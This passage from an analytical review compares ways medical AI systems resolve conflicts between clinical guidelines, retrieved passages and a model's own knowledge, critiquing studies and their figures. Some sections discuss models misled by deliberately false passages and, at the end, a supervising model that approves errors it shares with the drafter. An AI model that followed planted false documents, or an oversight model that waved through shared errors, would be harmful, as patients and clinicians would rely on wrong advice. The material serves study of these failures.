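Even a completed vote would only show what one particular panel agrees on. In ME/CFS, where members of NICE's committee left because they disagreed with its direction, the result could depend on how many exercise therapists, neurologists and patients the organisers invited. Haas and colleagues suggest choosing a panel from several disciplines by documented expertise, declaring conflicts of interest, and possibly adding a second panel with patient advocates. These measures make the choice of members easier to defend, but someone still has to choose them. If the votes remain split, the registry should record that the experts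 disagree. If they converge, the published consensus joins the existing guidelines and replaces them only if the societies that wrote them adopt it.

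## Rules for deciding which source prevails

After a system detects a disagreement, or finds one in a registry, it needs a rule for choosing which source the answer follows. Several simple rules are plausible, but each works well on some disagreements and badly on others.

### Seven simple rules

Always following the guideline works best when a panel has already settled the exact conflict. Some cancers of the womb lining look aggressive under the microscope but carry a mutation in a gene called POLE, and European guidelines classify them as low-risk whatever their appearance. A model that learned from average cases may instead judge them by appearance, because the mutation is rare. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the final decision to a fixed set of rules. Separate AI agents report on the tissue slide, the molecular data and the clinical record. If they report a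 POLE mutation, a rule assigns low risk, and no language model can overrule it. In data from 541 patients, the system broke a mandatory rule in 0.93% of the cases where one had been triggered. Most of the remaining failures arose earlier, when the system misread the molecular data, since a rule can act only on a mutation that has been reported. Following the guideline also fails when it does not fit the patient, as with the child having chemotherapy, or when it rests on retracted trials.

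Following the model makes sense for that child, and also when a search returns only loosely related passages. It fails when medical advice has changed since the model was trained. The 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure, for example, would not get the drug that current US guidance recommends.

Preferring the newest source would get this patient's treatment right, but it would also let a single new trial, such as the 2024 finerenone study, override a heart failure guideline.

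Preferring the strongest evidence is usually right when a randomised trial contradicts a laboratory finding. It is less helpful in the ME/CFS dispute, where it would give more weight to the benefits of exercise therapy than to its harms only because the trials measured the benefits better.

A more specific recommendation often deserves priority over a general one. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that sorts patients by urgency and selects one of 314 guidelines for each case. When two apply, the system chooses the one more specific to the part of the body, except that a life-threatening condition takes precedence. For example, a guideline on shoulder pain is more specific than one on chest emergencies, but a heart attack can cause shoulder pain. Specificity also cannot settle the conflict over SGLT2 inhibitors, because the two groups of patients only partly overlap.

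Deferring to the local source is right for the 46-year-old British woman with diabetes, because her statin decision depends on where she receives care. This rule works poorly when the local protocol is older than the national guidance it is meant to follow, or was written for a scanner shortage that has since ended.

The last rule is to follow the source that would do less harm if it were wrong. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that assigns each guideline a priority based on its risk, separately from how strongly the patient's details match it. Higher-priority guidelines appear earlier, so a clinician is more likely to notice an unlikely but dangerous possibility. But applying this rule to every disagreement would mean ordering a scan for almost every headache. The rule is also unclear when both errors are serious,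 as when a blood thinner might prevent a stroke or cause a bleed.

The rules can also contradict each other. For a patient in Manchester, a rule that prefers the newest guideline might select an American one, while a rule that prefers local guidelines might select an older British one. A system that uses several rules needs a way to rank them, and probability offers a common scale.

### How often the guideline is right in a disagreement

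Suppose that a question has two possible answers, such as prescribing a drug or not, and exactly one is right. Let g be the probability that the guideline gives the right answer as the system retrieves and applies it, and m the probability that the model's own answer is right. The two disagree only when one is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are:

only the guideline is right: g × (1 − m)

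only the model is right: m × (1 − g)

Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the guideline's chance of being right in a disagreement:

p = g(1 − m) / [g(1 − m) + m(1 − g)]

If the guideline is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the result falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 questions.

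| Outcome | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 855 |
| Only the guideline right | 180 | 45 |
| Only the model right | 80 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Guideline's share of disagreements | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The simplest probabilistic rule is to follow whichever source is right more often. If a guideline is right nine times in ten and a model is right 19 times in 20, the model should be right in most of their disagreements. The guideline's accuracy here also reflects errors in finding and applying it.

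When the two sources conflict, they may be about equally reliable. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which a model's own knowledge conflicted with outside evidence in 19.2% of cases. The outside evidence was right in 52.6% of those conflicts and the model in 47.4%, so a rule that always favored one source would have been wrong in about half of them.

The independence assumption often fails, because the two sources can share errors. If the guideline is right on a share g of questions, the model is right on m, and both are wrong on s, then only the guideline is right on 1 − m − s and only the model on 1 − g − s. For example, if the guideline is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, independence implies that both are wrong on 20 questions in 1,000. If both are wrong on 80 instead, the number of disagreements falls from 260 to 140, and the guideline is right in 120 of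 them, or 86%. The rule still picks the better source, but the 80 shared errors go unflagged because they cause no disagreement.

A more serious problem is that reliability varies from question to question. A model might be right only 30% of the time on advice revised after its training, and a guideline that is right 90% of the time would be right in 95% of their disagreements. For patients outside the population the guideline covers, it might be right 50% of the time and the model 80%, and the guideline would be right in only 20% of disagreements. The formula works in both situations only if the values of g and m fit the question.

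When a question has more than two possible answers, the guideline and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. If they gave different wrong answers in all 20 of the shared errors in the first column, the guideline would be right in 64% of disagreements, the model in 29% and neither in 7%.

### Unequal harms and the option of escalation

The most probable answer is the best choice only if both mistakes do equal harm. Let H_g be the harm of following the guideline when it is wrong, and H_m the harm of following the model when it is wrong. The expected harms are:

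follow the guideline: (1 − p) × H_g

follow the model: p × H_m

The guideline is the better choice when p is greater than H_g / (H_g + H_m). With equal harms, that threshold is 50%.

Suppose a patient might have bacterial meningitis. The retrieved guideline passage supports waiting for a test result, while the model's reasoning supports giving antibiotics at once. Assume an unnecessary dose of antibiotics causes one unit of harm and a wrong decision to wait causes 20. If the guideline has a 69% chance of being right, following it has an expected harm of 0.31 × 20, or 6.2, and following the model has an expected harm of 0.69. The system should follow the model, although the guideline is more than twice as likely to be right. It should wait only if the guideline's chance of being right is above 20/21, or about 95%.

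The system can also escalate, which means passing the decision to a clinician. The expected harm of escalating, E, includes the clinician's time, the harm of the delay and the chance that the clinician is also wrong. The system should escalate when E is lower than the expected harm of either automatic choice. If each mistake does one unit of harm and p is 69%, E must be below 0.31. In the meningitis case the limit is 0.69, but an hour's delay without antibiotics could easily do more harm than that.

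The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to assign a value to each harm, as Bowles and Caminati had to choose penalties for drug interactions. The calculation also needs probabilities, which many researchers have tried to get from the model's own confidence.

### Choosing the answer with the higher confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the average over an answer is a rough measure of the model's confidence. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether this average could settle conflicts between a model and a document. Of its almost 1,300 questions, 249 concerned drug doses and the rest covered general subjects such as news, sports records and place names, so the results are mostly not medical.

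Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer. They multiplied doses and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or comical ones. Six models answered each question with and without a document.

When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time, gave a third answer 6.5% of the time, and kept its correct answer only 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus did best, following the wrong document 31.3% of the time. The opposite error was much rarer. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time.

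Models were less likely to follow a document when the alteration was more extreme, so they were less likely to follow a tenfold dosing error than a 20% one. This offers little protection in medicine, where a real revision and a dangerous error can both be small. Models were also less likely to follow the document when their confidence in the original answer was higher. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that confidence cut the chance of following the document by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

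Wu, Wu and Zou turned the second pattern into a rule. The system compares the average token probability of its answers with and without the document, and uses the answer with the higher value. A document tends to raise the model's confidence whether or not the document is right, so the researchers also tried comparing percentiles. Suppose an unaided answer has a probability of 0.70, higher than 80% of unaided answers, and the answer with the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of answers given with a document. The first version would choose the document's answer, and the percentile version would choose the model's own. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

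| Rule | Correct | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Higher probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The shares cover all cases in which exactly one source was right, giving equal weight to cases where the model was right and cases where the document was right. This is why 30.4% is half of the 60.8% reported above. The equal weighting also overstates the rule's benefit. For every 100 conflicts in which the document is wrong, the percentile version prevents about 39 wrong switches. For every 100 in which the document is right, it makes the model keep about 13 more wrong answers. It therefore improves accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts.

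By the probability formula, if a guideline is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, the guideline is wrong in 31% of disagreements, and the rule would help slightly. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the guideline is wrong in 21% of disagreements, and the rule would do harm. These break-even points are only illustrative because the models in ClashEval are now several generations old.

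### Whether confidence can be trusted

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the model's success rate. Of 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations. Ten use token probabilities, 13 measure how consistent repeated answers are, and four have the model rate or check its own answer.

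None of these families is reliable in every setting. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities become less reliable after a model is trained to follow human preferences, and stated confidence is poorly calibrated without further training. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers.

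Incorrect retrieved documents make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on HealthContradict, the benchmark of paired health web pages. The study grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap was 5.7 percentage points with a correct page and 45.6 with an incorrect one, where the models stayed confident while their accuracy fell to 42.5%. Confidence was therefore least informative when a false document had misled the model, which is when an arbitration rule most needs it.

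This matters for escalation as well. Han and colleagues let the models answer only the questions on which they were most confident. With an incorrect page, this made accuracy slightly lower than answering everything. They then trained a detector to estimate r, the risk that an answer was both confident and wrong, and combined it with the confidence c:

score = 0.5c − 0.5r

When the models answered only the half of the questions with the highest scores, accuracy was 20.4 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. But the researchers trained a separate detector for each condition, so the one for incorrect pages was trained only on incorrect pages. In a working system, retrieved pages are not labeled by condition. A detector trained on other conditions did no better than chance on incorrect pages. The benchmark also reuses its questions across many page pairs, so a random split would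 put most test questions in the training data.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng et al., 2026) studies the related decision of whether to retrieve documents at all. The system first answers alone and searches only if its confidence is low. The paper evaluates the confidence score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. It tests Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of medical or biological questions.

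| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Change with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| Specialist | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

The model's confidence worked as a guide to when to retrieve documents on questions where documents made little difference, but it failed on the specialist questions, where they helped most. Four other confidence signals also failed on the specialist questions. Five attempts to correct the scores afterwards did not help, since the best policy after each correction was still to retrieve documents for every specialist question.

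The difficulty of the test explains part of this result. Specialist questions had ten options, so random guessing would score 10%, and many of the model's few right answers were probably lucky guesses. No confidence score could separate those from unlucky ones. Larger and newer models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was still a weak signal of correctness. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of a 200-question sample correctly, with an AUROC of 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.408, which means it tended to be somewhat more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

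### Using uncertainty to find documents that disagree

Liu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *TruthfulRAG*, use the model's uncertainty to choose documents instead of answers. They tested the method on general questions, not medical ones. It has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the retrieved text into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and the system links them in a graph.
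2. The system selects the chains of facts that best match the question.
3. The model answers once without documents and once with each chain, and the system measures its uncertainty each time.
4. The system keeps the chains that increase uncertainty by more than a set threshold, and the model writes its final answer from those.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when one continuation is much more probable than the others and high when several are about equally probable:

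H = −(1/L) × Σ p log₂ p

ΔH = H(with the chain) − H(without documents)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum covers the most probable candidates for each token. A chain passes if ΔH is above 1 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, or above 3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and colleagues reason that a fact that contradicts the model's knowledge should make the model less certain, so their filter keeps facts that seem to contradict the model and discards those that seem to agree. They intend this because they want the model to follow the documents. Their method has no step for deciding that a document is wrong.

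Entropy is also an imperfect sign of disagreement. Suppose each number is one token, and a model without documents assigns a probability of 0.9 to a treatment threshold of 140 and 0.1 to 130. The entropy is 0.47 bits. A confusing passage that makes four numbers equally likely raises the entropy to 2 bits, so the filter keeps the passage. A clear guideline that raises the probability of 130 to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits. The filter would treat this guideline as consistent with the model's original answer and discard it, although it changed the answer from 140 to 130.

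The researchers ran an ablation, removing one part of the system at a time, to show what the filter adds to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on four datasets.

| Version | FaithEval | MuSiQue | RealtimeQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 61.3% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 73.1% |
| Fact graph only | 69.3% | 77.8% | 84.1% | 78.2% |
| Filter only | 64.8% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| Both | 69.5% | 79.4% | 85.0% | 81.1% |

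Adding the filter to the graph improved accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The filter helped more when used without the graph, but the graph alone achieved most of the same gain. Perhaps both help mainly by removing distracting text. The answer keys also largely reward following the documents, since GPT-4o-mini scored only 4.6% on FaithEval without the documents. The results therefore don't show how the method would handle a retrieved guideline that is wrong.

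### A different rule for each type of conflict

*ConflictRAG* first identifies the type of disagreement and then applies a rule for that type. It is also a general system, although the paper's opening example is medical. In that example, a search on vitamin D returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 units a day and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800.

Its classifier labels each conflict between two documents as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion, and a language model takes over when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. The system then proceeds as follows:

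- In a temporal conflict, it favours the latest document and mentions that the advice has changed.
- In a conflict of opinion, it presents all the views and names their sources.
- In a factual conflict, it scores the documents and follows the one with the highest score.

The scoring covers authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. A language model rates each document from 0 to 1 on these criteria. A criterion gets more weight when the documents differ on it, because one on which they all score the same cannot separate them. The system then measures each document's distance from an imaginary document with the best score on every criterion and from another with the worst:

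closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

The document with the highest closeness prevails. In a check against human choices on 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for asking the language model to choose directly and 71.2% for using equal weights.

The ablation separates the effect of resolving conflicts from that of detecting them better than most. The full system correctly answered 71.4% of 500 general questions, most of which contained a conflict inserted by GPT-4o. Without the resolution step, the system still flagged conflicts, but its accuracy fell to 58.2%. Without detection, it had no conflicts to resolve, and accuracy fell to 54.8%. Detection alone therefore added 3.4 points, and resolution added another 13.2. Treating every conflict as factual lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, which supports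 matching the rule to the cause of the conflict. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the researchers estimate that its bias toward the system's answer format raised the score by up to 2.5 points.

In the probiotics dispute, the outcome depends on how the classifier labels the conflict. If it labels the conflict as one of opinion, the user sees both societies' positions. If it labels the conflict as temporal, ESPGHAN's position prevails because it is newer. The same happens if it labels the conflict as factual and the two documents tie on everything except date. The classifier chose the right category only 74.3% of the time and was least accurate on conflicts of opinion. It also has no category for differences between patient groups, so if the older vitamin D figure were for infants and the newer one for adults, the system could recommend the adult dose for a baby.

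When retrieved documents conflict with the model's own knowledge, ConflictRAG's only rule is to follow the documents. It detects these conflicts by comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval. In 81 of 100 test cases, it correctly identified whether there was a conflict.

### Telling a model to trust its own knowledge

A developer can also leave arbitration to the model. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) distinguishes fixed external rules from methods in which the model estimates how much to trust each source and then reasons to an answer. The easiest way to influence that reasoning is to add an instruction to the prompt.

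Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested such instructions on 3,629 questions about news events, so the results are general. Each question came with a true passage, a false one and one that did not contain the answer. Half of the events took place between 2020 and April 2024, before the models' knowledge ended, and half took place after it ended. The three most informative prompts were:

- The baseline prompt tells the model to use both sources and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes is correct.
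- The checking prompt tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from the passage or decline to answer.
- The own-knowledge prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading. If the passage contradicts what the model knows, the prompt says to "trust your knowledge; the context is likely wrong".

The table shows how often models adopted the false passage's answer on the older events. The last column combines the published results for questions that each model could and could not answer unaided.

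| Model | Baseline | Check the passage | Trust own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 92% | 66% |

The instruction to check the passage made every model easier to mislead, probably because it also gave the passage priority. A fluent, coherent falsehood passes a check for sufficiency and coherence. The instruction also reduced accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. In a further test on newer events, telling models to prefer the passage, without any check, also made them adopt false answers more often, which supports the explanation about priority.

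The own-knowledge prompt did much better on older events. It reduced false answers in all five models, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. GPT-5.1 had lost 552 correct answers under the checking prompt, and the own-knowledge prompt recovered 546 of them.

The same prompt helped less with questions about events after the model's training. Lai and Huang tested only o4-mini on these, using 902 questions. With this prompt, the model adopted 75.2% of false answers, down from 82.3% with the baseline prompt, but its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. A gentler version, which told the model to answer first and then compare its answer with the passage, did not reduce false answers.

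The 2.5-point loss probably understates the risk with revised guidelines. Most of the newer questions concerned recent events, so o4-mini had little old knowledge for the passage to contradict, and the prompt lets a model with no knowledge of a topic use the passage cautiously. But when a blood pressure threshold is revised, the model has learned the old number, and the prompt instructs it to treat the new one as probably wrong. To measure this risk, FutureBench would need questions whose established answers had changed. The models it tested are also well behind the current ones.

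### Rules that change from case to case

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) compares fixed rules with one that a program learns from examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered questions in seven medical test settings. Three are ordinary question sets, and four add a misleading passage or chain of reasoning, such as an invented excerpt from an outdated guideline. The table shows accuracy with misleading passages, accuracy on PubMedQA (questions written from research abstracts), and the average and lowest score across all seven settings.

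| Rule | Misleading passages | PubMedQA | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use own knowledge | 86.4% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Follow the passage | 54.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| Reconcile the two (Astute RAG) | 91.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| Learned rule | 88.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Every fixed rule did badly somewhere. The learned rule starts from the model's own answer and considers four alternatives, including the answers from following the passage and from reconciling it with the model's knowledge. It estimates how much more likely each alternative is to be right, using signals such as the model's confidence, agreement among the answers and a second model's opinion of the passage. Each alternative then gets a score:

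score = estimated gain − 0.25 × uncertainty of the estimates

An alternative that looks 10 percentage points more likely to be right, with an uncertainty of 20 points, gets a score of 5 points. The system normally changes the answer only when the alternative's score exceeds the original answer's by a set margin and the estimates agree closely enough. It relaxes this test when the second model rates the passage as trustworthy. Removing this exception reduced the lowest score across the settings by more than four points.

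The learned rule's advantage is mainly in its worst setting. On average, it beat the best competing method, InstructRAG, by only about one point, and the difference could be chance. A rule that always chose a correct answer when one of the five was correct would have averaged 90.9%, so the learned rule achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over the model's own answers. It also needs about six model calls per question and a set of questions with known answers to learn from. Because four of the seven settings contain deliberate falsehoods, distrustful methods score better on average than they would with a well-kept guideline library.

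A written test for new evidence is easier for a clinician to inspect than a learned score. In CLEAR, which is also medical, the system gets one answer from the model's own knowledge, one from a curated library and one from a web search. If the web answer contradicts the other two, it can replace them only if its evidence meets four conditions:

1. It directly addresses the question and the disagreement.
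2. It comes from credible and relevant sources.
3. It explicitly supports the new answer.
4. It explains why the competing answer is less appropriate.

A second check lets strong new evidence overturn an outdated consensus. If neither side has enough support, the system searches again for evidence on the disputed point.

For a revised guideline, these conditions would work better than an instruction to distrust the passage. A document that announces a lower blood pressure threshold and explains why it replaces the old one could meet all four. However, the fourth is hard to meet because many guidelines state a recommendation without mentioning the rival one.

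With OpenAI's o3-mini, CLEAR answered 88.3% of questions correctly across three multiple-choice sets, compared with 87.5% for the model alone and 83.2% with web search alone. A small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, gained more, rising from 66.6% to 73.7% on specialist exam questions, but some of that gain may have come from GPT-4o, a stronger model that ran the web searches. Wang and colleagues did not test the four conditions separately. When they removed only the follow-up search, the small model's accuracy across the three sets fell by 0.9 percentage points. On difficult open-ended health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242, so a procedure that helps a model choose exam answers can still worsen its replies to patients.

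## Using a second model as the arbiter

A system can have a language model settle the conflict instead of applying a rule. Three designs from 2026 divide this work among agents, meaning separate model calls with their own instructions. The main version of each design uses the same language model for every agent, so the "second model" is usually the first one with a new prompt.

### Turning disagreement into a search

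MA-RAG, the system in *From Conflict to Consensus*, starts from a multiple-choice question and looks for evidence when a model's repeated answers differ:

1. The model answers eight times without documents, with some randomness so that the answers can vary.
2. If all eight choose the same option, the system returns that option and stops.
3. Otherwise, the model reads the eight answers, identifies what they disagree about and writes four search queries.
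4. The system retrieves two passages for each query from a library of research abstracts, textbooks, clinical summaries and Wikipedia.
5. A small scoring model, trained on answers marked right or wrong, rates the eight answers and puts the best first.
6. The model answers eight more times, now with the passages and the rated answers in its context. The cycle repeats for up to eight rounds, and if the answers still differ, the majority wins.

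One question concerned a 65-year-old man with HIV and a low CD4 count. One answer recommended a pneumococcal vaccine and another a shingles vaccine, so the model looked up whether each was suitable for a patient with his CD4 count.

MA-RAG raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 55.4% to 62.2% on seven sets of medical questions, mostly from exams. A majority vote among 20 answers reached 56.7%, a team of collaborating agents 58.2%, and the best competing retrieval method 56.9%. The researchers then built the system up one part at a time.

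| Version | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 55.4% | |
| Repeated rounds without documents | 58.7% | +3.3 |
| Searches based on disagreements added | 60.6% | +1.9 |
| Rating of earlier answers added | 62.2% | +1.6 |

Almost half the gain therefore comes from letting the model revise its answers without new evidence. Another test breaks down the gain from retrieval. One fixed set of passages, found using only the question, raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.8%. Basing the searches on disagreements added only another 0.8 points, and part of that may come from the model receiving new passages in each round.

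The scoring model is also useful without the rest of the system. The hardest set, MedXpertQA, has specialist questions with ten options. Using the scoring model to pick the best of 20 answers, without retrieval, raised accuracy on this set from 16.1% to 20.4%. The full system reached 22.2%, so recognising good answers could account for about 70% of the gain. Extra computation is not enough by itself, since the vote among 20 answers scored only 15.7% despite generating about 10,100 tokens per question, compared with 514 for a single answer and 12,800 for MA-RAG.

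### Sorting the evidence before answering

MA-RAG never asks the model to weigh the documents against one another. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, give that task to a separate agent. Their system also takes an exam-style question and returns one option, but it has three agents:

- The interpreter extracts what the question asks, the medical terms and the constraints that matter, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, and writes a first search query.
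- The explorer retrieves 16 passages per query and judges whether they are sufficient. If they are not, it names the most important gap and writes up to three more queries for a second and final round.
- The arbiter removes repetition and writes a report that lists supporting evidence separately from conflicting or limiting evidence, with a source for each claim. In a second call, it chooses an answer from the report.

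In one case, a man developed pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital after a stroke. Standard retrieval found passages about pneumonia caught outside hospital and led the model to *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. SEMA-RAG's explorer detected that the passages did not distinguish the two settings and searched again. The arbiter's report then supported *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct option.

Huang and colleagues tested SEMA-RAG with five language models on five question sets, comparing it with three other retrieval methods and with each model answering without documents. SEMA-RAG beat the best alternative for each model by an average of 6.46 points. The gain was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and averaged 4.8 for the other four models. Gemini's baseline looks suspect because, without documents, it scored ten points below GLM-4.0-flash on one set of general medical questions but almost 15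 points above it on the US licensing exam.

The ablation used DeepSeek-V3.1. For PubMedQA, the researchers withheld the abstract on which each question is based.

| Version | US licensing exam | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 77.53% | 38.40% |
| Full SEMA-RAG | 89.95% | 59.20% |
| Without the interpreter | 85.47% | 54.20% |
| Without repeated search | 83.58% | 50.80% |
| Without the arbiter | 86.49% | 53.60% |

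Removing the arbiter lowered scores by 3.5 and 5.6 points, less than removing the repeated search did. These losses don't measure arbitration alone, because the arbiter also condenses the passages and discards irrelevant text before the model answers. To isolate the value of sorting evidence for and against, Huang and colleagues would have needed to test a version that writes an ordinary summary instead. They also didn't report results separately for questions on which the passages conflicted.

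The arbiter can commit too early. In a case of septic shock, the evidence showed the bacteria were Gram-negative, which ruled out two of the four options. Nothing in the report distinguished the remaining two, but the arbiter had to pick one and chose wrongly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the explorer should keep searching until the evidence supports one option and rules out the others.

### A third agent between two others

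Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration more directly in *MedGuards*. Their system checks clinical notes that contain at most one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two agents separately judge whether there is an error, and each gives its reasoning and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third agent reads the note and both agents' responses, then decides. The same procedure identifies the faulty sentence, and a final agent writes a correction.

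The task doesn't involve guidelines or retrieval, so none of the gain can come from finding more documents. Ma and colleagues compared the arbiter with voting on MEDEC, a benchmark of English notes. The table shows how often each version correctly judged whether a note contained an error.

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.9% | 53.9% |
| Agents that vote | 69.3% | 65.3% |
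| Agents with an arbiter | 71.3% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using several agents with more detailed instructions, before any arbitration. The arbiter added 2.0 points for Gemini and 4.2 for GPT-4o-mini. When the agents had to find the faulty sentence, it added 5.2 and 6.1 points, respectively.

The 2.0-point gain is within the system's ordinary variation. Another ablation changed only the input to the sentence-finding agents. Those agents act after the yes-or-no judgement and cannot affect it, yet Gemini's accuracy on that judgement ranged from 68.2% to 71.3%.

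Ma and colleagues also counted the outcomes when the first two agents agreed about whether a note had an error and when they disagreed. Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro was the strongest model they tested.

| Outcome | Doubao | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed and were right | 658 | 502 |
| Agents agreed and were wrong | 160 | 223 |
| Agents disagreed, arbiter right | 50 | 97 |
| Agents disagreed, arbiter wrong | 57 | 103 |

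When the two agents disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the arbiter was right in 47% of cases with Doubao and 48.5% with GPT-4o-mini. A coin toss would be right half the time, so reading the agents' reasoning and confidence gave the arbiter no visible advantage. Ma and colleagues interpret the same figures as a sign that the agents partly complement each other.

GPT-4o-mini's counts also imply an overall accuracy of 64.8%, not the 69.5% in the comparison with voting. The counts may come from a different run, but at 64.8% the arbiter would not outperform voting.

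Using a different model as the arbiter had mixed results. When Gemini was the arbiter for two GPT-4o-mini agents, error-detection accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.2%. But a team with one agent from each model and Gemini as arbiter found the faulty sentence in 63.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for an all-GPT team and 58.3% for an all-Gemini one.

### A supervising model in a study of cancer patients

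A tumour board is a meeting where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's diagnosis and treatment. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) tested an AI system on real cases. The study included 728 patients, four regional cancer hospitals, and 37 doctors from general and rural hospitals.

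The system converts a US cancer guideline, the patient's data and the doctor's question into structured records, and GPT-5.1 Thinking drafts a recommendation from them. A second call to the same model, acting as supervisor, compares the draft with the guideline and the patient's profile, lists any problems and gives a concordance score from 0% to 100%. If the score is at least 80%, the system makes any minor corrections and delivers the recommendation. If the score is lower, or the supervisor finds a critical safety problem, the system withholds the recommendation and the doctor must revise the case and run it again.

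| Who decided | Patients | Time to recommendation | Diagnosis or plan changed within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board alone | 226 | 36.9 minutes | 28.1% |
| AI alone | 206 | 22.4 minutes | 24.3% |
| Board and AI | 147 | 29.2 minutes | 14.7% |

Each of the other 149 patients had a single doctor, who used the AI. For this group, the paper reports the doctors' decision times and opinions of the system, but not how often plans later changed.

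Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report concordance scores or say how many recommendations the supervisor corrected or blocked, or how often the AI and the board disagreed. They also did not test the system without the supervisor. The study therefore provides no evidence that the supervisor improved any recommendations.

More human discussion could explain the lower rate of changes in the combined group, since the board reconsidered a case whenever its decision differed from the AI's. The paper describes no random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. A later change of plan also doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake, because a cancer can progress or a patient can decline a treatment.

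Some of the figures are inconsistent. The 14.7% is 19 of the 129 patients still in the study, but the paper also reports that 20 patients in this group had a change of treatment plan alone. The group's preparation and decision times add up to 31.8 minutes, not 29.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, after the study had finished collecting the board's reports, so the paper's description of the AI cannot be accurate for the whole study.

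The patients were aged 20 to 60, had newly diagnosed cancer and had no other moderate or severe illness. This excludes most people with multimorbidity, for whom guidelines are especially likely to conflict.

### When the arbiter shares the error

A supervisor can only catch mistakes it does not make itself. Suppose a drafting model and a supervising model each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the supervisor will be wrong on only about 10 of the 100 questions the drafter gets wrong. If the two learned from similar data, it might be wrong on 60 of them.

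| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Draft wrong, supervisor objects | 90 | 40 |
| Draft wrong, supervisor approves | 10 | 60 |
| Draft right, supervisor objects | 90 | 40 |
| Draft right, supervisor approves | 810 | 860 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 60 of 920 (6.5%) |

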